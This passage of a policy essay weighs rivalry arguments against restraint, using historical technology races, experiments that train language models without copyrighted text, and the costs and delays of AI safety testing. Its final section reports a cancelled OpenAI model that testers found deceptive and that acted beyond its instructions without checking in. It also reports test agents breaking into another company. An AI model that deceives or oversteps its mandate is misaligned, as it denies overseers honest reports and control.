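Anyone who warned in 1969 that the Soviet Union would develop biological weapons regardless, and would succeed, would have been right. As far as anyone knows, though, the Soviet Union never used them against the United States, and the programme's known victims were mostly Soviet citizens. American nuclear weapons would probably have deterred an attack whether or not the country also had anthrax bombs. Restraint turned out well, but this depended on having another deterrent. The outcome also doesn't show that the danger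 was small, because a worse accident or a theft could have spread disease well beyond the Soviet Union.

### The supersonic airliner

Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, an airliner that would fly at about twice the speed of sound, and the Soviet Union was working on a similar plane, the Tupolev Tu-144. The US government responded by paying most of the cost of developing a larger and faster American plane, which Boeing was to build. Supporters warned that without it the United States would lose its lead in aviation, along with thousands of jobs and billions of dollars in exports. The government forecast that airlines would buy about 500. Opponents objected to the expense, to sonic booms and to possible damage to the ozone layer. The officials Nixon asked to review the project in 1969 were mostly against it, but he backed it anyway. Congress cut off the money in March 1971.

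Both rivals had flown their planes by then, so their efforts were clearly real. Both planes eventually carried passengers, but the Tu-144 made only 55 passenger flights, and only 14 Concordes entered service, all with the national airlines of Britain and France. The two governments never recovered their development costs. Meanwhile, Boeing sold its slower 747 around the world.

The warning was correct about what the rivals would do but overstated the harm to America of letting them do it. This was partly luck, since oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, and a supersonic plane burns a lot of fuel per passenger. American rules against supersonic flight over land also hurt Concorde, and Congress might have been more tolerant of sonic booms from an American plane. But the critics had doubted the economics before the oil shock.

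### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry announced a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason with stored knowledge and understand ordinary speech. Americans had reason to take this seriously, because an earlier programme of joint research had helped Japanese companies catch up in memory chips, and those companies were about to overtake American producers. In a widely read 1983 book, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned that the United States could lose its lead in computing.

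The Pentagon's research agency launched its Strategic Computing programme the same year and spent about $1 billion on it over the next decade. The rivalry claim also weakened a legal constraint on joint research. American companies feared that competitors could sue them under antitrust law for three times any damage if they did research together. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 required courts to weigh the benefits of joint research, and it limited damages to the actual loss if the partners had notified the government.

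Japan spent roughly $400 million on the project and built several experimental machines with many processors working in parallel. But ordinary computers improved so fast that few people wanted specialised ones. When the project wound down in 1992, it had not come close to its most ambitious goals. Japan was certainly trying, but it failed, so the third question does not apply.

The policies are harder to judge than the claim. Research on parallel computing was probably worth funding whatever Japan did, and the change to antitrust law was mild. A false claim about a rival can lead to a sensible policy, but that policy then has to be justified on other grounds.

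### Technologies that people chose not to pursue

| Case | Was the rival trying? | Did it succeed? | Were those who held back harmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | Not on the scale needed | No | Nobody held back |
| Missile gap | Yes, but slowly | Not by 1961 | Nobody held back |
| Hydrogen bomb | Yes | Yes, in 1955 | Nobody held back |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | No known attack |
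| Supersonic airliner | Yes | Technically, not commercially | No |
| Fifth Generation | Yes | No | Nobody held back |

In four of the six cases, the country that heard the warning went ahead, so its experience cannot show what it would have lost by holding back. Only the cases of biological weapons and the supersonic airliner provide evidence on the third question. Both turned out well, but two good outcomes are very weak evidence. Even in a random sample, they would be consistent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with restraint causing harm up to 78 percent of the time.

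Cases of restraint are therefore worth collecting. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but left it alone because of concerns about harm to others. AI Impacts co-founder Katja Grace has suggested candidates including geoengineering, gene drives and human cloning.

Critics doubt that the temptations to develop these technologies were strong, as Barnett and his co-authors did with human cloning. The project's definition is meant to exclude weak temptations, but it is hard to apply. Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons were of little use, and many members of Congress thought the supersonic airliner would lose money. Neither case clearly qualifies, because self-interest may explain the decision just as well as concern for others. Even a long list of genuine cases would show only that restraint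 is possible, not how often people attempt it and fail.

Grace also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the historical record. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, written as worldspiritsockpuppet, she imagines several cities, each hurrying to drag a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies drag in theirs. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. Seeing the neighbours pull harder shows that they want a horse, but not what is inside. Concorde fits the analogy because it turned out to bring large debts. The analogy works less well for a weapon that a rival can aim at others, since a city may be harmed by what its neighbour brings in even if it keeps its own gates shut.

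### Why famous cases are a biased sample

People remember a false alarm when it leads to something enormous, such as the Manhattan Project, and when participants like Rotblat or Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on the missile gap, later write about their regrets. An accurate warning that led to sensible preparations is less memorable, and a warning that everyone rightly ignored may not be recorded.

Suppose governments hear 100 rivalry claims and 30 of them are false. If historians write about 30 percent of the false ones but only 10 percent of the true ones, the books will contain nine false claims and seven true ones. A reader would conclude that most rivalry claims are false, although 70 percent were true. Nobody can calculate a correction for this bias, because the real proportions are unknown.

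Cases that point the other way are easy to choose. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month. Belfield mentions underestimates like this and suggests that governments may have judged their rivals correctly in the Dreadnought battleship race of the early 1900s. When a reader complained that such cases had not affected the essay's conclusions, Belfield replied that the essay was a cautionary tale and made no claim about which mistake is more common.

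Some cases also share a cause. Before the missile gap there was a "bomber gap", in which American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of long-range bombers, but it built only 93 of the main type they feared. Counting this as a second, independent false alarm exaggerates the evidence, because many of the same agencies were guessing about the same secretive country, with the same interests at stake.

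The six cases therefore cannot provide a base rate for *q* in the way that the surveys of regulatory costs can. They are more useful for showing how forecasters went wrong. In the German, Soviet missile and Japanese cases, people saw what a rival was capable of and assumed that the rival was using that capability fully, or that its effort would succeed. Direct evidence corrected the first two mistakes, but how soon it can correct such mistakes depends on the technology. A missile base is visible from space, and a hydrogen bomb test spreads debris that aircraft can collect. But a laboratory that grows anthrax for weapons looks much like one that makes vaccines, which helped the Soviet Union hide the scale of its programme for almost two decades.

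## Copyrighted training data: testing a claim of impossibility

To test a claim that nobody can build a good model without certain text, researchers can train two models of the same size and design for the same length of time, leave the text out of one, and compare the results. If both do equally well, a model of that kind doesn't need the text. If the model trained without it does worse, the gap shows how much the text contributed. Comparing commercial models can't settle the question, because they differ in much more than their data.

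Researchers have tried three rules for leaving text out of training data. The strictest keeps only text in the public domain or licensed for anyone to reuse. A milder rule keeps the open web except for sites whose owners have opted out. A Norwegian team removed books and newspapers controlled by publishers but kept ordinary web pages, many of which are also under copyright. A model that does well under one rule might do badly under another.

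Researchers describe a model's size by its number of weights, or parameters, and its training by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it processes. They compare models on benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions.

### Openly licensed text only

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of text from 30 sources. These include scientific papers, program code, court opinions, Wikipedia, books published before 1929, and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. They left out text generated by language models. They also left out collections whose licences they did not trust, because people often repost others' work under licences they have no right to grant.

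The first tests compared small models that differed only in their training data. Each had 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 28 billion tokens. The model trained on the Common Pile beat those trained on earlier collections of openly licensed text on every benchmark. Compared with a model trained on FineWeb, a well-filtered collection of ordinary web pages, it did better on academic knowledge but worse on most other benchmarks, especially on everyday common sense. One likely reason is that the Common Pile contains few personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sports.

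The two Comma models that followed were larger, with 7 billion parameters each. The first, trained on 1 trillion tokens, beat models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the benchmarks, and was far better at programming. The second, trained on 2 trillion tokens, performed about as well as Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023, and two other models with similar training budgets. On most benchmarks it scored lower than Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model trained on 36 trillion tokens.

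Qwen3 had 18 times as much training as Comma and used newer methods, so the gap between them does not measure how much performance is lost by respecting copyright. But it does suggest that the supply of licensed text is a problem. To reach 2 trillion tokens, Kandpal and colleagues had to reuse text, some of it up to 16 times, and a model learns less from each repetition. Their experiment refutes the claim that nobody can train a competent model on licensed text, but it doesn't show that there is enough such text to train a leading one.

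Results from a smaller 2026 model are consistent with this. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) reports that a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on the Common Pile was the best open model of its size on standard language tests, but still scored below the models the paper classes as legally risky.

Openly licensed text is much scarcer in other languages. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest collection in German, which has about 155 billion tokens, less than a tenth of what Comma used. Nearly half of it comes from newspapers, mostly old ones in historical archives. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes 36 billion Dutch tokens that no other training collection contains, alongside English, German and Danish text and code.

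That corpus is part of the training data for GPT-NL, a Dutch model built by public research institutes under an even stricter rule. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* explains that the model's developers also avoid "share-alike" licences, which require anyone who adapts a text to publish the result on the same terms. This excludes Wikipedia. To make up some of the shortage, the developers negotiated with Dutch publishers, who agreed to supply archives from more than 30 news titles, according to TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025). TNO expected the archives to double the amount of high-quality Dutch text.

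Open Future's *GPT-NL respects copyright* argues that the model's training data still lacks the volume and variety of the open web, which news archives and government records cannot supply. That is plausible, but comparing GPT-NL with commercial models would not prove it. The Dutch government gave the project €13.5 million, according to CIO Platform's *Dutch GPT‑NL is ready for use* (2026), so a weak result could just as easily be due to too little money as to too little text.

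### Honouring opt-outs

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask specific automated crawlers to stay away. Since mid-2023, many large publishers have used it to block AI companies. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured what developers lose by complying. They define the data compliance gap as the difference in performance between models trained with and without the blocked text.

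Researchers started with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and deleted every page from sites that were blocking AI crawlers in January 2025, including pages collected years earlier. This removed 8 percent of the tokens. They then trained one model of 1.5 billion parameters on the full collection and another on the reduced one, for 100 billion tokens each. Across ten benchmarks, the model trained on the reduced collection averaged 42.8 and the other averaged 42.5. A third model, trained after they also removed 1,158 news publishers, averaged 42.6.

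The averages show no loss, but the test was not very sensitive. The model that honoured opt-outs leads only because of a single benchmark. Without that one, it averages 41.1 against the other model's 41.4. Both differences are too small to mean much when there is only one model of each kind. Models this small also do little better than chance on some benchmarks, so those benchmarks can reveal little about what a model loses by honouring opt-outs. Both models scored 32 percent on a broad test of knowledge where guessing would get 25, and about 20 percent on a test of common sense where guessing would get 20.

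Opt-outs also remove less text than they seem to. In the full collection, 0.354 percent of documents shared a long passage with the *New York Times*. After the deletions, 0.267 percent still did, largely because other sites had republished the articles. The experiment therefore measured the effect of honouring opt-outs as they work in practice, which a legislator considering an opt-out rule needs to know, but it does not show that journalism is unnecessary for training models.

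Fan and colleagues did find a loss in medicine, using a different test. They took a model that had trained for 1.6 trillion tokens without the blocked sites and continued its training for another 100 billion, with or without medical pages from those sites. Adding the pages raised the model's score from 61.4 to 63.0 on questions drawn from biomedical research, and from 44.5 to 46.9 on claims about public health and science. When they ran the same comparison on a model with much less training, they found no consistent effect. A gap near zero in a small, briefly trained model may therefore grow in a larger one.

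The best evidence at a larger scale comes from Apertus, a pair of models built mainly by two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that applying the same rule to pages collected since 2013 removed about 8 percent of the English text and 4 percent of the text in other languages. The models have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and were trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. The larger one averaged 67.5 on general language tests, level with the 67.3 of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, but was well behind on factual knowledge, at 58.9 against 66.7.

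Hernández-Cano and colleagues do not report a matching model trained without the opt-outs, so their results don't show whether the opt-outs caused that gap. Apertus also devoted about 40 percent of its training text to languages other than English, which may have contributed. Its smaller version, with the same opt-outs, beat Llama 3.1 8B on factual knowledge by 56.9 to 53.2. Missing text may matter more to large models, or something may have gone wrong in training the large one. It scored only two points higher than the small one, and its developers suspect that they set its learning rate (how much the weights change at each step) too low. Apertus establishes that a public project can honour opt-outs at this scale and still produce a useful model.

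### Removing publishers' books and newspapers

Norway's Ministry of Culture wanted to know how much publishers' works contribute to language models, so that it could design a way to pay for those works. In *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) describe training 17 models, each with 7 billion parameters, with the publishers' consent.

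The clearest comparison is between two models trained from scratch for the same number of steps. One was trained on 40 billion words of web pages, official documents, code and older books. The other was trained on 82 billion words, including nearly every book in Norwegian and most of Norway's newspapers. The second model did 6.73 percent better on average across 28 tasks, such as summarising, translating and answering questions.

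To see which works helped, the team continued training the first model on different selections of the publishers' material. Newspapers improved its results by 6.37 percent and non-fiction by 3.22 percent, while fiction made them 1.40 percent worse. A scheme that paid authors according to these scores would give novelists nothing, even though fiction made the model's writing more varied and the benchmarks did not test storytelling.

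Both comparisons probably overstate how much publishers' works in particular help. The second model trained from scratch had twice as many words to learn from, so part of its advantage may come from having more text of any kind. The models in the follow-up had more training than the original.

The team also repeated the main comparison starting from the weights of Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English. This time publishers' works made very little difference. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that the total amount of text may matter more than its source, in which case other text can replace publishers' works, or that Mistral's training data may already have included similar works, so both models had learned from them. Mistral has not disclosed that data, so nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right.

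When the team told its partners the results, some rights holders objected to the release of models trained on their newspapers, even though the newspapers were in the smaller collection. The team removed about a billion words and trained replacement models, which performed about as well. So newspapers were valuable as a group, but a developer could lose some of them without hurting performance much. This weakens a single publisher's bargaining position more than it weakens the position of publishers acting together.

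There is some similar evidence for English books. *Stacked from One* (2026) reports that models were worse at predicting text when their further training left out Books3, a large collection of copyrighted books.

### What the experiments leave open

| Experiment | Text left out | Largest closely matched comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kandpal and colleagues | Everything without an open licence | 1.7 billion parameters, 28 billion tokens | Better on academic knowledge, worse on common sense |
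| Fan and colleagues | Sites that had opted out | 1.5 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | No clear overall loss; a small loss in medicine in a separate test |
| Hernández-Cano and colleagues | Sites that had opted out | None | Level with Llama 3.1 70B on language, behind on facts |
| de la Rosa and colleagues | Publishers' books and newspapers | 7 billion parameters, about 256 billion tokens | 6.73 percent gain when the works were included |

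None of these experiments shows whether a developer could build today's best models under any of the three rules. The largest matched comparison used 256 billion training tokens, and even Qwen3 8B, a small model from 2025, was trained on about 140 times as many. The experiments also don't refute what OpenAI told the House of Lords in December 2023 about the leading models of that time. GPT-4 scored 86 percent on a broad test of knowledge that year, and the final version of Apertus 70B scores about 70 percent on the same test. The two developers ran the test somewhat differently, but that is unlikely to explain a 16-point gap.

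The effect of leaving text out could grow or shrink as models get larger. Larger models retain more rare facts, so specialised sources may matter more for them, as the medical result hints. But the Norwegian result with Mistral suggests that any one source matters less once a model has learned from many others. Recent models have also improved through practice on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and this practice doesn't require novels.

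The fact that nobody has built a leading model from licensed text alone is weak evidence that it can't be done, because only a few companies can afford to try, and most of them are defending lawsuits in which success would help the plaintiffs. Those companies are also best placed to produce better evidence. They could train matched pairs of models at several sizes, with and without unlicensed text, and publish whether the performance gap widens as the models get larger. The smaller pairs would cost a tiny fraction as much as a frontier model, so it is reasonable to expect this test from a company that asks a legislature to act on its claim of impossibility.

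### Synthetic text as a substitute

If licensed text is too scarce, developers could have a model write more. The French company PleIAs and several universities tried this in *It's All Training*, published in September 2026. They used models to generate about 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and worked reasoning from some 58,000 Wikipedia articles, then trained new models only on this text.

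The results were good for such small models. One with 600 million parameters beat two otherwise identical models, one trained on Wikipedia itself and the other on educational documents, by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice questions. It scored 4.7 points below Qwen3's model of the same size, which had more than 200 times as much training. But it did poorly on tasks where broad knowledge of the web helps, and the method can't teach a model facts that are missing from the chosen articles. When the researchers asked their largest model about subjects outside those articles, it declined to answer 67 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a similar model trained on the web.

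The models that wrote the synthetic text had to learn to write from other text. The researchers adapted Google's Gemma 3 12B, using examples produced by a frontier model. Google trained Gemma partly on web documents and has not published the collection, which very probably includes unlicensed text. The experiment therefore very probably still depended on unlicensed text, though indirectly. Apertus has a milder version of the same problem, because its developers used a Qwen model to grade its answers in the last stage of training.

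A fair test would use synthetic text from a model trained only on licensed text. Comma would qualify, though its text would probably be worse than Gemma's. Kandpal and colleagues kept synthetic text out of the Common Pile because nobody has established whether a model trained on unlicensed works can produce text that is free for anyone to use.

Even so, if synthetic text works as well for large models, the industry needs unlicensed text only to train the few models that generate it, and other developers can train on their output. That would require a much smaller exception to copyright than letting every developer copy everything.

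### What permission would cost

A company that can't prove impossibility can still argue that paying for text would be ruinously expensive. The best evidence on books comes from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which authors sued the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. Later it bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books and scanning books Anthropic had bought were both fair use, but building a permanent library of pirated copies was not.

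Anthropic bought and scanned books, which showed that it did not need to pirate them, though piracy was cheaper and quicker. In September 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 works. It announced the same month that it had raised $13 billion from investors, so the settlement was large but affordable. Williams (2026) considers it a pittance in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*. The essay estimates that the settlement makes up most of what AI companies currently expect to pay the people whose work they trained on, while the companies hope for trillions in revenue.

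The $3,000 compensates for past piracy and does not license any future training. Licences for individual books can cost a similar amount, though. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some of its authors half of a $5,000 fee for letting an AI company train on a book for three years.

The cost of training on books depends heavily on what the law requires. As a rough calculation, suppose a developer wants seven million books. If it only has to own a copy of each, and buying and scanning one costs $20, it pays $140 million. If it has to license each one for $3,000, it pays $21 billion. Meta, which spent around $70 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025, could pay even the higher figure with some difficulty, but hardly any other company could. An executive who says that copyright would make training on books unaffordable may therefore be right if the law requires developers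 to license every book, but wrong if they only have to buy a copy of each.

Text from the web is harder to price. Kandpal and Raffel, who both worked on the Common Pile, estimated in a separate paper what it would cost to pay people to write the text that models learn from. Even at very low wages, the total came to billions of dollars. Williams cites their finding that this would exceed every other cost of making a major model, and infers that the text accounts for most of a model's value.

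But this is the cost of writing the text again from nothing, and a licence should be far cheaper. The owner of a web page has already written it, usually for some other purpose, and can license it to several developers while continuing to publish it. No single licence has to cover the full cost of writing the page. The estimate is a useful measure of how much work developers have drawn on, but it greatly overstates what they would have to pay in a working market.

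### Transaction costs and small companies

Developers have a better argument that finding the owners and negotiating with them could cost more than paying them. Gienapp and colleagues, who have no commercial interest in saying so, call it infeasible to get consent from authors across the web. Suppose a collection of web pages has 100 million owners, and finding each one and agreeing terms takes $10 of staff time. The developer would spend $1 billion before paying anybody, and most owners would receive less than the $10 spent on reaching them. Books have fewer owners, but Meta still had trouble finding anyone entitled to license them.

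These costs depend on the type of rule. Under an opt-out rule, owners who object have to act, and the developer only has to read their robots.txt files, which can be done automatically. Fan and colleagues and the Apertus team both did this on academic budgets. A rule that requires permission in advance is much more expensive, unless an organisation can license on behalf of many owners at once. The Dutch news publishers licensed their work this way for GPT-NL, and Nordic countries have long had laws that let such an organisation license works by non-members, unless those authors object. Such schemes work best for newspapers, books and music, whose owners already have organisations, and would do little to help license a billion forum posts.

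The other argument is that a rule meant to restrain large companies could protect them from new competitors, if only Google and Meta can afford the licences. What happened to new apps after the GDPR is a reason to take this seriously. The large companies also hold text that nobody else can get, including their users' posts, and their earlier models were trained on works that a newcomer would now have to license.

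But the burden on newcomers again depends on the rule. Honouring opt-outs costs them very little, and anyone can download the Common Pile for free. GPT-NL obtained its news archives on a total budget smaller than what many start-ups raise. A legislature that required licences could set fees as a share of revenue, so a company with no customers would pay almost nothing. The argument about newcomers is a good reason to reject a flat fee per work. It is a weaker reason to create an exception for everyone, because that would also let Google and Meta use the works for free.

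### The shift to rivalry

In March 2025 OpenAI made a different kind of argument in its response to a White House request for ideas for a national AI plan. It credited fair use with much of America's success in AI and criticised the European Union's opt-outs for making access to data less predictable, particularly for small newcomers. It also warned about losing the race to China, which it presented as a matter of national security.

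In principle, experiments like those above can test OpenAI's earlier claim about what it takes to train a model. A successful model trained on licensed text would also be relevant to the claim about China, because a constraint can give a rival the lead only if it slows American companies down enough. Such a model would not be enough to refute that claim, however.

On current evidence, honouring opt-outs would probably not change who leads in AI. It removed 8 percent of the English text and had no clear effect on general performance, although nobody has measured the effect on a frontier model. A rule that allowed only openly licensed text might well change who leads, because the Common Pile supported about 2 trillion tokens of training, with heavy repetition, while Qwen3 used 36 trillion. Hardly anyone proposes that rule. Most authors and publishers who sue want payment, and a developer that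 pays can use the same text as its Chinese competitors. Payments would then change who leads only if they took enough money from research and computing, and a settlement the size of Anthropic's would not take that much from the richest companies.

OpenAI's conclusion would not follow even if American companies did need every available text to stay ahead. Governments that requisition land or ships in wartime normally compensate the owners. If national security requires access to books, Congress could give developers the right to use them for a fee set by law. Developers would get the same text, and authors would lose much less. Anyone who defends unpaid use on security grounds therefore has to explain why paying authors would be dangerous.

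President Trump came close to offering such an explanation when he presented the plan in July 2025. He said that paying for every article and book was not doable and that China wasn't doing it. The first point is about transaction costs and is somewhat persuasive for material from the web. The plan itself took no position on copyright.

After most respondents to its consultation objected to a copyright exception with an opt-out, the British government announced in March 2026 that this was no longer its preferred option. It did not choose another, and said it would not reform copyright until it was confident that the change would benefit the economy and the public. Developers who want a broader exception therefore have to supply the evidence. The most useful evidence would be the matched comparisons that only they can afford to run at full size.

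## Safety testing: measuring delay and cost

AI companies already test their models before release, so hardly anyone argues that a duty to test would make frontier models impossible. Opponents usually argue instead that testing would delay models, make them more expensive or drive developers away.

### Four costs to measure

The direct expense of testing is what a developer spends on staff, computing and outside testers. Developers know this figure but rarely publish it.

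Delay is the number of days between a model's release and the date the company would have released it without safety testing. The second date is hypothetical, and companies often announce no release date or one they would have missed anyway.

Abandoned projects are even harder to count. Researchers have to estimate how many products would have appeared without the rule, as the study of apps after the GDPR tried to do.

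Finally, a firm can leave a market or keep a product out of it. In 2024 Meta withheld from the European Union a version of its Llama model that could interpret images, blaming unpredictable regulation. Its main complaint was about how regulators applied the GDPR to training data, so the decision should not be counted as an effect of the EU's AI Act.

### California's two bills

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the bill would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training, build in a way to shut a model down, and submit to outside audits. It would also have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

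Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to State Senator Scott Wiener that his AI safety bill, SB 1047, would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that it would hurt academics and small developers. Wiener replied that the bill covered any company doing business in California, so a company could not have avoided it by moving its head office to Texas. His point addresses the prediction about companies leaving but not the one about slower innovation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so nobody can test either forecast.

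Newsom then asked a group of experts, including Li, for advice, and a year later he signed a milder law, SB 53. It applies to developers who have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Before releasing a new frontier model, they must publish a report on it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.5% of the cost of a $200 million training run.

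SB 53 doesn't require any particular test, and it lets a developer release a model that did badly on one unless the developer's own framework forbids it. Legislators also dropped a yearly outside audit that would have started in 2030 and was probably the bill's most expensive requirement. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the official summaries of successive versions, and the audit appears in an earlier version but not in the final one.

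Trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, still opposed the bill. OpenAI made a narrower complaint about duplicated work, asking Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already accepted similar European or federal commitments.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, with some provisions following later (National Law Review, *California’s SB 53*, 2026). San Francisco-based OpenAI has since released models at what Gangwar (2026) called "breakneck speed" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. That counts against any forecast that SB 53 would halt AI development in California. But it is weak evidence about the cost of mandatory testing, because SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish and follow plans like those many had already promised to write.

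### The price of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. When the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, it estimated that complying would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000. Checking compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs come to 5 to 9 percent of the system's value.

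The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published much larger figures that July. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, Mueller (2021) estimated that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20 percent. Mueller also estimated that a small company with one high-risk system might pay up to €400,000 and lose 40 percent of its profits.

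Mueller drew on the same study as the Commission, and three researchers who had worked on it objected. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*, Laurer, Renda and Yeung (2021) explained that the study's figure of 17 percent in added costs applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to be 5 to 15 percent of the total. The figure was also calculated for a company that did not already meet any of the requirements. If a tenth of AI spending goes to high-risk systems, adding 17 percent to that tenth raises total spending by only 1.7 percent.

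Most of the €400,000 was the cost of setting up a quality management system, a set of written procedures for checking a company's own work. The study estimated this cost at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year for maintenance. A maker of medical devices already has such a system, but a start-up may not. Mueller's figure was therefore too high for most companies other than start-ups, while the Commission's headline figure was too low for start-ups because it left this expense out.

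These forecasts can't yet be compared with actual outcomes. Most high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products a year later. In July 2026, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The Commission had proposed a delay partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Companies therefore had a good case that the original timetable was unworkable, but this doesn't confirm the €31 billion estimate. The extra time may also make compliance cheaper than anyone forecast, as it did with CFCs.

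None of these figures measures the cost of testing a frontier model. The AI Act covers such models in separate rules, which legislators added after 2021 and which began to apply in August 2025.

### How long testing takes

OpenAI spent six months testing and adjusting GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Outside testers usually get much less time. METR, a nonprofit that checks frontier models for dangerous abilities, received an early version of GPT-4.5 a week before OpenAI released the finished model in 2025. METR had four weeks to test GPT-5 later that year, and it did not assess the model's alignment or how people might misuse it.

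A developer can prepare a launch while outsiders test the model, so METR's four weeks of access to GPT-5 may have delayed its release by less than four weeks, or not at all.

Automated tests can be cheap. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (2025) reports running nine models on nine benchmarks, more than 21,000 attempts in all, for about $40,000. Experts who spend weeks trying to make a model misbehave cost far more, though probably still little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that training can cost.

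The safeguards a developer adds in response to a test may cost more than the test itself. OpenAI now monitors its GPT-6 Astra model for unauthorised actions whenever the model uses tools for a customer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure.

### Two models that OpenAI held back

The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported on 8 August that OpenAI had paused some work on Astra because the model was so good at hacking. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 26 days after that report. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) puts the delay to parts of the model's development and release at "several weeks". Testing accounts for only part of that time, because OpenAI was also securing its own research systems after agents it was testing broke into another company in July.

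The tests showed that Astra could find unknown flaws in well-protected software and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It found two such flaws during one test, and OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before release. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that improvement probably came from training before the delay, and OpenAI has not separated it from the improvement made during the delay.

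OpenAI never released the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September it confirmed that it had cancelled an October launch because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Testers had found high levels of deception, and the model did more than they had asked without checking with them.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, so customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for an upgrade to Astra, depending on when in October the cancelled model would have appeared. In the meantime, OpenAI released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. However, the upgrade may have been worth less than the benchmark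 suggests, because *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers of GPT-6.2 complained of unproductive loops and tasks that ended too soon.

Measuring only the delay omits the money OpenAI spent on GPT-6.1 Astra, the cancelled model. OpenAI may have recovered some of that money by reusing the work, but nobody outside the company can say how much, if any, or whether Astra was better than its replacement.

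OpenAI made this decision itself and chose the standard it applied. An opponent of regulation could cite the decision as proof that companies don't need a law, but a company with less money or a closer rival might set a lower standard. Companies can also change their promises, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

### A 30-day test, worked through

Suppose a law requires 30 days of testing before release. Let *s* be the share of that testing which can run alongside work the developer would do anyway, such as fixing bugs and preparing the launch. The delay in days is then

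*d* = 30 × (1 − *s*).

How much users lose also depends on how fast models improve. METR found in 2025 that the length of the software tasks models could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and more quickly in the most recent years. If task length doubles every *D* days, a delay of *d* days shortens the tasks that the best available model can complete by a fraction

1 − 2^(−*d*/*D*).

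The table gives this loss for several values, counting a month as 30 days.

| Share of testing done alongside other work | Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 days | 9% | 16% | 29% |
| Half | 15 days | 5% | 8% | 16% |
| Four-fifths | 6 days | 2% | 3% | 7% |

The loss ranges from 2 to 29 percent. METR's access to GPT-5 suggests that much outside testing can happen in parallel, which supports the bottom row. The Astra case is a reason to take the upper rows seriously, because OpenAI stopped some of its training altogether.

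These losses do not grow over time if work on the next model continues during the test, because every model then reaches users the same *d* days late.

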